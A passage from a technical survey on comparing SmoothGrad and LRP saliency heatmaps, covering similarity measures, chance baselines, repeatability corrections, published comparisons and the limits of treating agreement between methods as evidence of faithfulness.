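| Spearman | 0.60 | 0 | The difference between strong pixels and faint ones |
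| Top-3 overlap | 2 of 3 | 1.1 of 3 | Order within the top set, and everything outside it |
| Intersection over union, top 3 | 0.50 | 0.26 | The same as top-3 overlap |
| Sign agreement, top 3 | 2 of 3 | 1.1 of 3, as no value is negative | Signs outside the top set |
| SSIM, one window | 0.69 | Near 0 | Whether a low value comes from noise or a different pattern |

The Spearman figure is lower than the Pearson figure mainly because of the last pixel, which SmoothGrad ranks eighth and LRP ranks fourth. In a photograph of an animal, most pixels may be faint background whose order is close to random, and each counts as much as a pixel on the animal. Spearman can therefore be low when two heatmaps look almost the same. Conversely, Pearson can be high for maps that otherwise differ because they share one bright spot. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports both measures for maps made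 before and after randomising a network's layers. At the classification layer, Spearman fell more steeply than Pearson.

A top-3 overlap of 2 out of 3 is weak evidence of agreement, because two unrelated maps of eight pixels would share at least 2 of their top 3 pixels in 29% of cases. The overlap expected by chance, as a fraction of the top $k$, is $k$ divided by the number of pixels, so an overlap of 30% is weak for the top quarter of an image and strong for its top 1%. Intersection over union adds no information if both top sets have $k$ pixels, because it can be calculated from the overlap. It is more useful when the sets differ in size, for instance if each contains all pixels above half of its map's maximum.

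Krishna and colleagues also define a stricter measure, rank agreement, which counts only top features that have the same position in both lists. In the example it is zero, because SmoothGrad and LRP put the first two pixels in opposite order. Krishna and colleagues consider top-k measures better suited to larger image segments than to single pixels, which is sensible because it matters little which of two neighbouring pixels on a horn ranks 40th.

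Sign agreement is worth reporting because top-3 overlap by size ignores sign. If the first LRP value were −8 instead of 8, the overlap would still be 2 of 3, but sign agreement would fall to 1 of 3. The Pearson correlation would drop from 0.69 to −0.26, and taking absolute values would return it to 0.69. When most values in both maps are positive, sign agreement can be high by chance, so it should be compared with its own chance level.

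SSIM compares the maps in small windows and averages the results. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give the formula for one window as

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{C_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{C_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{C_2 + 2\,c_{AB}}{C_2 + v_A + v_B}.$$

The first factor of SSIM compares the means $m_A$ and $m_B$, and the second uses the variances $v_A$ and $v_B$ and the covariance $c_{AB}$. The example maps have the same mean and nearly the same variance, so SSIM is about equal to Pearson. If we double the LRP map, Pearson stays at 0.69 but SSIM drops to 0.43, so both maps need to be on the same scale before we calculate SSIM.

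Binder, Weber and colleagues prove that uncorrelated noise is enough to push SSIM towards its minimum. When the covariance is zero, the second factor is $C_2/(C_2 + v_A + v_B)$. For maps scaled from 0 to 1, $C_2$ is usually 0.0009, so the factor is about 0.04 for two uncorrelated windows with standard deviations of 0.1. A SmoothGrad map made from too few copies may therefore appear to disagree with LRP only because it is noisy.

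In faint regions, the same constant has the opposite effect. If the standard deviations are 0.005 and the means are equal, two unrelated windows have an SSIM of 0.95. Sparse heatmaps have many such windows, so their average SSIM can be high even if the maps highlight different objects. The problem is much worse if the maps run from 0 to 1 but the software sets the constants for values from 0 to 255, because the second factor then can't fall below 0.98 for any pair of windows.

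Pearson, Spearman and top-k overlap are enough for most comparisons, with sign agreement added for signed maps. SSIM is harder to interpret and mainly useful for comparison with older studies. It is best to choose the measures before seeing the results, because with six measures at three patch sizes, at least one result will probably look good.

### A floor for the agreement

Whether a correlation of 0.4 is high depends on what unrelated maps would score. The simplest baseline uses random maps. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) measures the similarity between pairs of them and finds averages of about 0.01 for Spearman and 0.01 to 0.04 for SSIM with a window 7 pixels wide. These values show that the measures work as intended, but they are a very low baseline because real heatmaps are smoother than random pixels and tend to have their strong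 values in similar places.

The correlation expected by chance also depends on the number of values in each map. If the values are independent, the correlation between two random maps typically differs from zero by one over the square root of that number, which is about 0.004 for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image and 0.06 for a 16 × 16 grid. A smooth map has far fewer independent values than pixels, so chance correlations fall further from zero. Shuffling pixels one by one destroys the smoothness, so a permutation test that does this underestimates how far they fall.

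Maps of different images give a more demanding baseline. The researcher pairs the SmoothGrad map of one image with the LRP map of another, repeats this for many pairs and measures agreement in the same way. Photographers usually put the subject near the middle, so both maps will often be brighter there whatever the image shows. If maps of the same image correlate at 0.50 and maps of different images at 0.20, only the excess over 0.20 is evidence that the methods agree about the particular image.

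A third comparison uses an edge detector, which depends on neither the network nor its training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly similar to the maps of some explanation methods. The researcher computes an edge map of the image and correlates it with the SmoothGrad map and with the LRP map. An edge map has no negative values, so the researcher should drop the signs from both heatmaps for this test only.

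If both heatmaps follow the edges closely, a partial correlation estimates how much agreement is left once the edges are taken into account:

$$r_{SL\cdot E} = \frac{r_{SL} - r_{SE}\,r_{LE}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SE}^2)(1 - r_{LE}^2)}},$$

where $S$, $L$ and $E$ stand for the SmoothGrad, LRP and edge maps. If SmoothGrad and LRP correlate at 0.60 with each other and at 0.70 with the edges, the partial correlation is only 0.22. That doesn't make the heatmaps wrong, because a network may well rely on edges. But most of their agreement could then have been predicted from the photograph alone.

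### A ceiling from repeatability

Random error in SmoothGrad limits how well it can agree with anything. Write the measured SmoothGrad map as $\hat S = S + e$, where $S$ is the map that infinitely many copies would give and $e$ is the sampling noise. If the noise is unrelated to both $S$ and the LRP map $L$, it adds nothing to the covariance but does add to the variance:

$$\mathrm{cov}(\hat S, L) = \mathrm{cov}(S, L), \qquad \mathrm{var}(\hat S) = \mathrm{var}(S) + \mathrm{var}(e).$$

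Repeatability is $R = \mathrm{var}(S) / \mathrm{var}(\hat S)$, so dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R}.$$

Here "true" means the correlation between LRP and the noise-free SmoothGrad map at the same σ. The table covers a true correlation of 0.60 and the case where the two maps are identical.

| Repeatability | Measured correlation if the true one is 0.60 | Highest possible correlation |
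|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.94 |

The maximum possible agreement is the square root of repeatability. A repeatability of 0.67 gives a maximum of about 0.82, so comparing a measured agreement of 0.49 with 0.67 makes the two methods seem closer to the maximum than they are.

Low repeatability is especially misleading in a sweep over σ. If repeatability falls as σ rises, the measured correlation could drop from 0.57 to 0.32 while the true correlation stays at 0.60, and heavier smoothing would seem to reduce agreement between the methods.

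Dividing the measured correlation by $\sqrt{R}$ undoes the effect. This correction has long been standard in psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied reliability measures from that field to scores of how faithful a map is, and found that these scores can also be statistically unreliable.

The correction applies to Pearson correlations between signed maps and assumes that the error is unrelated to the map. That assumption fails once the signs are dropped. Spearman correlation and top-k overlap don't follow the formula exactly either, so for these it is safer to add copies until the result stops changing.

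The noise must also be unrelated to the LRP map, which is usually a fair assumption. If the researcher also averages LRP over noisy copies, the two methods need separate noise draws. Using the same noisy images for both could give the maps some of the same random errors and so raise their agreement. With separate draws, the researcher should divide the measured correlation by the square root of the product of the two repeatabilities.

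When repeatability is low, a small error in $R$ has a large effect on the corrected correlation. If the measured correlation is 0.32 and $R$ could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.34, the corrected value lies between 0.55 and 0.65. Using more copies is better than relying on a large correction, and the report should give the measured value next to the corrected one.

### Reporting the spread over images

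An average correlation of 0.50 could mean that every image is close to 0.50, or that half are at 0.90 and half at 0.10. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* compares explanation maps from different network architectures and finds low to moderate average correlations, with strong agreement on some images and weak agreement on others. Agreement can easily vary in the same way between two methods applied to one network.

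For someone looking at a single heatmap, the median, quartiles and a histogram of the correlations are more useful than a small standard error, which describes how precisely the average is known. If the correlations have a standard deviation of 0.20 across images, the average over 400 images has a standard error of 0.01, but correlations for individual images still vary with a standard deviation of 0.20.

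It also helps to give each image its own floor by comparing its SmoothGrad map with the LRP maps of, say, 20 other images. The researcher can then report how many images score above their floor and inspect the rest. The researcher should also calculate repeatability for each image, because some low correlations may come from averaging too few noisy copies.

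## What published comparisons have found

There is little published evidence on how well SmoothGrad and LRP heatmaps agree. Koenen and Wright ran both on one network and compared every pair of methods, but they used tabular data and don't give a number for this pair in their text. Of these two methods, Krishna and colleagues tested only SmoothGrad, and Higgs and colleagues tested only LRP. Both teams also tested gradient × input, which equals LRP-0 on a ReLU network, so we can use it to connect their results and get a rough idea of what agreement to expect, though not a measurement of it.

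### SmoothGrad against gradient × input

Krishna and colleagues compared SmoothGrad, the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. Instead of using gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP change parts of the input many times and fit a simple model to the outputs. The team reports testing eight predictive models on four datasets: criminal defendants' records (COMPAS), German credit applications, news articles and photographs.

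The COMPAS data have only seven features per defendant, and the neural network has four hidden ReLU layers. SmoothGrad agreed strongly with the plain gradient and disagreed strongly with gradient × input on every measure the team used. They averaged gradients over 1,500 noisy copies of each input, so random error is unlikely to explain the disagreement. On this network, gradient × input is the same as LRP-0 with biases in the denominators, so SmoothGrad also disagreed strongly with LRP-0.

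The gradient-based methods ranked the words in news articles fairly similarly. The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that doesn't rely on ReLU, so gradient × input can't substitute for LRP.

For photographs, they ran ResNet-18 on 1,449 images with 200 noisy copies each. The average rank correlation between SmoothGrad and integrated gradients was 0.001, and they describe the disagreement between other pairs of gradient-based methods as similarly high. This looks alarming, but a little algebra shows that a value near zero is what we should expect if the rankings kept the signs. Let $g$ be the gradient at a pixel and $x$ the pixel's value after normalisation, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ across the image. If the gradients average zero and are unrelated to the pixel values, then

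$$\mathrm{corr}(g,\ xg) = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + s^2}}.$$

For an image of average brightness, $m$ is about 0 and so is the correlation, even though both maps contain the same gradient. A bright image with $m = s$ gives a correlation of 0.71, and a dark one with $m = -s$ gives −0.71. An average correlation near zero can therefore hide strong agreement on bright photographs and a strong reversal on dark ones. Taking absolute values raises the correlation from 0 to 0.62 when $m = 0$ and the values are normally distributed. Integrated gradients also multiplies a gradient by the image, or by its difference from a reference image, so the same reasoning applies to it.

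LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on the same photographs, but they scored whole regions of the image instead of pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement may depend on how finely the image is divided. That is plausible, but LIME and KernelSHAP also work in much the same way, which could also explain their agreement. Adding up the gradient maps over the same regions would have distinguished between the two explanations.

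The paper's text doesn't give a single summary figure such as "median rank correlation below 0.5". Such a figure would not be very informative, because the results range from 0.001 to 0.90, and it could not cover LRP.

In the paper's interviews, 21 of the 25 data scientists (84%) said they had often encountered disagreement between explanation methods. They all worked at technology and financial companies in the United States and were describing explanation tools in general, so the 84% doesn't measure how often heatmaps disagree. In a separate online study, 14 of 19 practitioners had encountered the problem. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules, such as preferring the newer or better-documented method, five had no way of resolving it, and two used a further measure such as fidelity.

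### A comparison that includes both methods

Koenen and Wright repeated the COMPAS comparison with a ReLU network of their own and added LRP. Their SmoothGrad maps averaged 50 copies at a noise level of 0.2. They measured agreement in three ways:

- **Feature by feature.** Take one feature, such as age, and correlate the values that two methods give it across all defendants.
- **Defendant by defendant.** Take one defendant and compare how two methods rank the features, using Kendall's rank correlation, which depends on how many pairs of features are in the same order.
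- **Top two.** Count how many of a defendant's two most important features have the same rank under both methods.

The rankings for single defendants often disagreed, as Krishna and colleagues had found. But the feature-by-feature correlations were high, except for methods based on the plain gradient, including SmoothGrad.

Koenen and Wright's regression example, in which $X_1$ averages 0 and $X_2$ averages 2, helps explain how both can be true. For a case with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$, measuring contributions from zero gives 1 and 2, which ranks $X_2$ first, while measuring them from the average gives 1 and 0, which ranks $X_1$ first. Yet across all cases the two methods' values for $X_2$ differ by a constant 2, so they correlate perfectly. Koenen and Wright conclude that most of the reported disagreement comes from different baselines.

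This argument works for two methods that both measure contribution, but not for plain SmoothGrad and LRP, because plain SmoothGrad measures sensitivity, and changing the baseline can't turn a sensitivity into a contribution. In simulations with centred inputs, Koenen and Wright found that most methods agreed, except for the plain-gradient group and LRP-αβ. The LRP-αβ exception matters for heatmaps because many LRP users apply that rule in the convolutional layers.

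A high feature-by-feature correlation is also less reassuring for photographs than for tables. Age means the same thing for every defendant, but the pixel in row 50, column 80 may be part of a gazelle's ear in one photograph and grass in the next. People looking at a heatmap compare pixels within one image, which is like ranking the features for one defendant, and agreement on those rankings was poor.

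The choice of measure doesn't always affect the results this much. *Time to Focus* (2022), a time-series benchmark, compares attribution methods by Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and the overlap of the top 10% of features. The overall pattern was the same under all three measures, and KernelSHAP agreed least with the other methods.

### How far LRP departs from gradient × input

Higgs and colleagues trained a Lorenz-63 network with three inputs and three outputs. They explained every output at 500 points, which gave 4,500 values per method, and correlated the methods across all of those values.

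| Pair | Correlation with signs | Correlation of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input and LRP-ε or LRP-γ | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Gradient × input and LRP-β, β = 0 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Plain gradient and gradient × input or LRP | −0.08 to 0.02 | Up to 0.35 |

Higgs and colleagues saw the drop from 0.95 to 0.68 after changing the rule in only one layer. Their LRP-ε map used ε = 0.1 in every layer, and the β = 0 version differed only in the layer before the output. A typical image heatmap uses β = 0 or a similar rule in many layers, so it may depart much further from gradient × input. Higgs and colleagues also expect the gap to grow in more complex models.

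The near-zero correlations for the plain gradient fit the formula above, because the team had centred the inputs. The correlation of absolute values is lower than the 0.62 that unrelated inputs and gradients would give. This may be because multiplying by the input shrinks the largest gradients, since the Lorenz forecast is most sensitive near the centre of the system, where two of the three variables are close to zero.

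SmoothGrad with a little noise would probably behave much like the plain gradient on this small network. If so, its signed correlation with LRP should be about zero, but much higher after multiplying SmoothGrad by the input. How well this applies to photographs depends on how stable the gradient is.

### SmoothGrad against itself

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, in *SAM* (2020), measured how much explanations change when the user changes a setting. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and two ordinary classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, along with a robust version of each, trained on images altered to cause misclassification. The robust networks were less accurate (51% and 56%, against 69% and 76%), but their gradient maps had visible structure without smoothing.

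They first varied the noise level, comparing SmoothGrad maps made at σ = 0.2 with maps of the same images at σ = 0.1 and 0.3. The average rank correlation was 2.5 times as high for the robust GoogLeNet as for the ordinary one. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the ordinary network's average was at most 0.4. In the news-article test by Krishna and colleagues, LIME had rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 with the other methods. The data are too different for a strict comparison, but SmoothGrad results at two ordinary noise levels can evidently differ as much as results from two different methods.

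Some of this disagreement is probably random error, because each map averaged only about 50 copies. The size of that error can be estimated from a test by Bansal and colleagues, who compared the plain gradient maps of each photograph before and after adding noise at a level of 0.1. The average rank correlation was about 36 times as high for the robust networks as for the ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary networks averaged at most about 1/36, or 0.03. With that value, the repeatability formula gives $k \approx 35$ and a repeatability of 0.59 for 50 copies, so two SmoothGrad maps made at the same σ might correlate at only 0.6. This estimate is rough, because it puts a rank correlation into a formula for ordinary correlations, and it may be too high, because 0.03 is an upper limit.

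Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the sample count. With σ fixed at 0.15, they compared maps from 50 copies with maps from 100, 200, 500 and 800. The maps hardly changed for the robust networks. For the ordinary ones, similarity was lower on all three measures, although the maps could look stable. The visual plateau that Smilkov and colleagues reported at 50 copies therefore does not reliably show that the maps have stabilised numerically.

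We can use the same figures to estimate how well SmoothGrad × input agrees with LRP-0 on photographs. LRP-0 contains the plain gradient at one image, and by the reasoning above that gradient would correlate with a 50-copy SmoothGrad map at about $\sqrt{0.028 \times 0.59} = 0.13$. Multiplying both by the image leaves the correlation roughly unchanged if pixel values and gradients are unrelated. So on an ordinary GoogLeNet or ResNet-50, pixel-by-pixel agreement might be 0.13 or lower, even though both maps measure contribution. Adding up values over patches should raise it, and so might a smoother LRP rule, but these predictions still need testing.

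Bansal and colleagues used gradient × input as a stand-in for LRP instead of running LRP itself, and counted that method as having no settings. This is fair for LRP-0, but anyone who uses other rules has to choose them layer by layer. LRP heatmaps made with different rules can disagree with each other, and the Lorenz result shows how much one such choice can matter.

They also found that smoothing makes maps of different classifiers look more alike. They compared SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 with plain gradient maps of the robust one. In one photograph, SSIM rose from 0.52 without smoothing to 0.67 with 50 copies and 0.74 with 800, and the trend was the same on average and on the other two measures. They warn that this could mislead users about how similar the two networks are. Part of the rise is expected, because averaging more copies removes random error. A researcher who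 raises $n$ and sees SmoothGrad move closer to LRP therefore can't yet conclude anything specific about LRP, since SmoothGrad may be moving closer to many other maps too.

### Photographs and newer networks

Some image studies ran SmoothGrad and LRP side by side for other purposes. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) covers SmoothGrad, LRP-ε and a preset that combines several LRP rules, on a convolutional network that distinguishes birds from dogs, and measures similarity with SSIM and Spearman correlation. Its gradient × input results are not a safe substitute for LRP-0, because they multiply the image by the absolute value of the gradient, which breaks the equality between the two methods. Valle and colleagues, discussed earlier, also ran both SmoothGrad and LRP on one task, using VGG-16.

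These image results date from 2020 to 2022 and come from convolutional networks. Work from 2025 has extended both methods to vision transformers, but how well they agree there is still unsettled. Mehrpanah and colleagues had no LRP result for ViT-B16. Binder and colleagues measured how fast averaged maps stabilize on Swin-V2-Tiny, but did not measure whether two methods match. The older figures are also a weak guide to transformers, where gradient × input no longer equals LRP-0, so the studies above can't be linked in the same way.

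| Study | Model and data | Methods compared | Measure | Result | SmoothGrad and LRP pair reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | ReLU network, COMPAS | SmoothGrad and gradient × input | Six measures of rank, sign and overlap | Strong disagreement | No, LRP not tested |
| Krishna and colleagues | ResNet-18, 1,449 photographs | SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | Spearman, by pixel | 0.001 | No, LRP not tested |
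| Koenen and Wright | ReLU network, COMPAS | All pairs, including SmoothGrad and LRP | Feature correlation, Kendall, top-two rank agreement | Rankings disagree; feature correlations high outside the plain-gradient group | Included in a matrix, with no figure in the text |
| Bansal and colleagues | GoogLeNet, 1,735 photographs | SmoothGrad at σ = 0.2 and at 0.1 or 0.3 | Spearman | At most 0.4, inferred from a ratio | No, LRP not tested |
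| Higgs and colleagues | ReLU network, Lorenz-63 | Plain gradient and gradient × input or LRP | Pearson, with signs | −0.08 to 0.02 | No, SmoothGrad not tested |
| Higgs and colleagues | ReLU network, Lorenz-63 | Gradient × input and LRP | Pearson, with signs | 0.95 for LRP-ε and LRP-γ; 0.68 for LRP-β with β = 0 | No, SmoothGrad not tested |

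## What agreement does and does not show about faithfulness

Even if a careful comparison finds a high correlation, such as 0.8, between the SmoothGrad × input map and the LRP map of a photograph, this only measures how similar the two maps are.

### Four cases

Some invented examples show all the combinations of agreement and faithfulness.

**The maps agree and are faithful.** A network recognises gazelles by their horns. Both maps highlight the horns, and covering the horns sharply lowers the gazelle score.

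**The maps agree and are unfaithful.** Another network identifies gazelles by dry grass, because nearly every gazelle in its training photographs stood in some. The grass is close to the average colour of the training set, so its input values are near zero, and both SmoothGrad × input and the usual LRP rules assign little relevance to such values. Both heatmaps show a bright animal on an empty background, and the user wrongly concludes that the network recognised the animal.

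**Both maps can be faithful and still disagree.** Suppose a linear classifier scores school buses by adding the brightness of a yellow panel to five times the brightness of a thin stripe. In one photograph, the panel's brightness is 0.9 and the stripe's is 0.1. The panel contributes 0.9 to the score and the stripe contributes 0.5, so LRP ranks the panel first. The gradients are 1 for the panel and 5 for the stripe, so plain SmoothGrad ranks the stripe first.

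**The maps disagree and are unfaithful.** Suppose a network detects pneumonia in chest X-rays from a hospital's watermark in the corner. The SmoothGrad map is mostly speckle because it averages gradients over only ten noisy copies of the X-ray. The LRP map highlights the ribs because the software applies the wrong rule in one layer. Neither map shows the watermark.

Often only one of two conflicting maps is unfaithful, and comparing them doesn't reveal which one.

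The maps in the grass example may be defensible, in that average-coloured grass adds nothing compared with an average-coloured image, but this doesn't help a user who wants to know whether the network would still recognise a gazelle on a beach. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that accepted criteria for faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of their criteria, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, come from work on text. Sufficiency measures whether the prediction holds when only the highlighted parts remain, and comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when those parts are removed.

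Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict, for example in a network that gives a full gazelle score when an image shows either both horns or the whole face. Map A highlights both horns, and map B highlights one horn and half the face. Keeping only A's pixels preserves the score and keeping only B's destroys it, so A does better on sufficiency. But removing A's pixels leaves the face intact and the score unchanged, while removing B's spoils both cues, so B does better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine which criterion to use, and that the choice should depend on the intended use. A report that calls a map faithful therefore has to name its criterion.

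### Where agreement comes from

Ideally, two maps agree because the network relies on the pixels they highlight. If the gazelle score depends on the horns, then SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over nearby images, and LRP, which divides the score layer by layer, should both highlight them.

Shared mathematics can produce agreement too. LRP-0 and gradient × input match on any ReLU network, faithful or not. A less obvious case is the theorem by Agarwal and colleagues that links SmoothGrad to a version of LIME. For noise with standard deviation σ, they show that the expected SmoothGrad value of pixel $i$ is

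$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(a_i,\ S_c(a)\big)}{\sigma^2},$$

where $a$ is a noisy copy of the image. This formula contains no gradient, so a method that only runs the network on altered images can estimate the same map. A user who sees a gradient method and a perturbation method agree might think that two unrelated techniques have confirmed each other. But the theorem guarantees the match for any network, even an untrained one, and any difference comes from using too few copies. Neither outcome is evidence about faithfulness.

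The photograph and the processing can also create agreement. None of the comparisons described so far separated these causes for SmoothGrad and LRP, but each one suggests a check:

- **Edges.** If both maps mostly trace outlines, they should agree about as well for a network trained to tell day from night in the same photographs.
- **Multiplication by the input.** Comparing the maps only among pixels of similar value removes most of the agreement that comes from the shared image.
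- **Heavy smoothing.** Maps of different images, smoothed in the same way, show how much agreement this produces.

### When two correct maps disagree

The school bus example is a linear model, where sensitivity and contribution are both easy to calculate. Koenen and Wright found a similar split in simulations with trained networks. They generated tabular data from known formulas so they could compare each method's values with the true contributions. For continuous features, SmoothGrad's correlations with the true contributions varied widely around zero, no better than guessing.

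Another simulation tested how well each method identified the 10 of 20 features that affected the outcome. SmoothGrad was nearly perfect for linear effects and did very well for non-linear ones, where LRP-0 performed poorly. SmoothGrad values that were useless for one purpose were therefore excellent for identifying relevant features.

Some of the disagreement did matter, though. LRP-0 came close to the true contributions when effects were linear but matched them only moderately when effects were nonlinear. The networks may account for part of that gap, because the true values describe the formula that generated the data, which a trained network only approximates.

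If multiplying SmoothGrad by the input removes most of its disagreement with LRP, the disagreement probably came from comparing sensitivity with contribution, although some of the improvement will come from the image the two heatmaps then share. If the disagreement remains and repeatability is high, the next things to check are the noise level, the LRP rules and the software.

### How much agreement should count

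The argument for treating agreement as evidence of faithfulness is that methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to pick the same wrong pixels. SmoothGrad can go wrong because of too few copies or too much noise, and LRP because of a bad choice of rule or a mistake in custom code. None of these errors should make both maps highlight the same corner of an X-ray. With 50,176 pixels, two unrelated maps would share about 5 of their top 502, so chance can't explain an overlap of 250.

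This is a good argument, but it depends on the errors being independent. Agreement is strong evidence against a bug in the LRP software, because such a bug wouldn't affect SmoothGrad. It provides little evidence against an error that affects both maps, such as the missing grass.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that the two maps are either both faithful or both unfaithful, and that the probability of both being faithful is 0.6 before anyone compares them. Faithful maps agree 90% of the time. If unfaithful maps agree 20% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

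$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = 0.87.$$

The table varies how often unfaithful maps agree and keeps the other numbers fixed.

| How often unfaithful maps agree | Probability of faithfulness after agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If shared artefacts make unfaithful maps agree 70% of the time, agreement only raises the probability that the maps are faithful from 0.60 to 0.66. If they agree 90% of the time, the probability stays at 0.60, because agreement is equally common whether or not the maps are faithful. These figures leave out the case in which only one map is faithful, which would also make disagreement harder to interpret.

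More images don't solve the problem, because if edges cause the agreement on one photograph, they probably cause it on the others too. Treating ten agreeing images as independent evidence would raise 0.60 to 0.95, even in the 70% row, and would probably overstate the evidence for faithfulness.

Using several methods helps only if their errors differ. In the interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 22 of the 25 data scientists said they almost always use several methods to explain the same prediction. If those methods include SmoothGrad and the matching version of LIME, those two should count as one method.

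### An impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at a basic task, which is to tell how the output responds when one feature changes near the input being explained. An example is telling whether the output rises or falls.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over a baseline, such as a black image or the training data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties under mild conditions, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many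 combinations of the other features.

There are two further assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces farther away. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

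The idea behind the proof fits in a model with a single pixel $v$. Take $v = 0.5$, with black ($v = 0$) as the baseline, and compare two models:

$$f_A(v) = \begin{cases} 2.25v & v \le 0.4 \\ 0.5 + v & v > 0.4 \end{cases} \qquad f_B(v) = \begin{cases} 2.75v & v \le 0.4 \\ 1.5 - v & v > 0.4 \end{cases}$$

Near 0.5, making the pixel brighter raises $f_A$ and lowers $f_B$. But both models output 1 at $v = 0.5$ and 0 at $v = 0$, so every complete method gives the pixel a value of 1 in both. A user who sees only that value can't tell which model is which. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build such pairs for any two local behaviours by changing the model away from the point being explained. If a decision rule based on the attribution recognises every rising model at least 80% of the time, it also calls some falling model rising at least 80% of the time, so in the worst case it is no better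 than guessing "rising" at random 80% of the time.

In this example, integrated gradients and SHAP agree perfectly on both models, yet neither reveals the direction. The value of 1 is the correct difference from black, but it is a mistake to use it to predict what a small change would do.

The theorem's proof uses models on which all complete and linear methods agree. The theorem therefore doesn't show that disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey say it does.

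### Does the theorem cover SmoothGrad and LRP?

It doesn't cover SmoothGrad, which Bilodeau and colleagues list among the methods that are not complete and linear. In the one-pixel example, SmoothGrad with little noise correctly gives about 1 for $f_A$ and −1 for $f_B$. But with σ = 0.2, almost a third of the noisy copies fall below 0.4, where $f_B$ is steep, and the average slope of $f_B$ becomes +0.16, which has the wrong sign for small changes around 0.5.

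For LRP, the answer has to come from the definitions. Completeness requires the right total for every model and every baseline, but LRP doesn't take a baseline, and its total is at best the class score itself. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly. (LRP-0 is complete for a black baseline on ReLU networks without biases, but those networks can't bend freely enough to meet the richness assumption.)

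The same failure can still happen with LRP, depending on how the software treats biases. Written as small ReLU networks, $f_A$ and $f_B$ need a bias to bend at 0.4. If LRP-0 includes biases in its denominators, it equals gradient × input and gives 0.5 for $f_A$ and −0.5 for $f_B$, which distinguishes the models. If the software leaves biases out to conserve relevance, so that the map sums to the score, LRP gives 1 for both and no longer shows that they respond in opposite directions.

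Methods the theorem doesn't cover can also be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested methods on three image datasets: handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. They trained ten networks on each dataset and tested a sample of ten pixels in 20 images. The tasks included predicting whether brightening a pixel would raise the output and finding pixels to which the output was unusually sensitive. Every method they tried, which included SmoothGrad but not LRP, was close to random guessing on the images, although SmoothGrad and the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data.

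This is a harsh test for a heatmap, because users mostly care about regions, not single pixels. The SmoothGrad noise may also have been too strong. The paper puts 0.1 where the variance normally goes, which would make σ about 32% of the pixel range.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question, then querying the model directly. For a 10-pixel watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 model runs would detect the model's dependence on it over 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too steeply.

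### Three responses to disagreement

Krishna and colleagues treat disagreement as a warning that users may be relying on misleading explanations. One data scientist they interviewed had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards denying a loan and another in which it counted against denial, and would trust the prediction only with the first. But choosing the more sensible explanation is risky, because a badly trained model may really have learned something perverse. Disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but maps that measure different quantities often disagree even when neither is misleading.

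Sarpong and Commey take nearly the opposite view. They say that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which assumptions the user prefers. This argument fits the distinction between sensitivity and contribution well. But taken too far, it would excuse any disagreement, including one caused by a software error. A user can reasonably refuse to compare two maps only if they can state what each one should measure and have checked that the software computes it.

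The remaining option is to train the network so that its explanations agree. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) do this in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* by adding a training penalty for low correlation between the plain gradient and integrated gradients, using both the values and the ranks. A weight λ sets how much this penalty counts relative to accuracy.

They tried it on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each, using small networks with three hidden layers. With λ = 0.5 on housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96% on unseen cases. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which weren't part of the objective, rose from 56% to 79%. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. They didn't test images or LRP.

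### Does trained-in consensus mean faithfulness?

Schwarzschild and colleagues present consensus as a sanity check, since the choice of method matters less when the methods agree. They don't claim that consensus alone makes a model more interpretable. Consistency between methods is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the heatmaps are faithful to the model.

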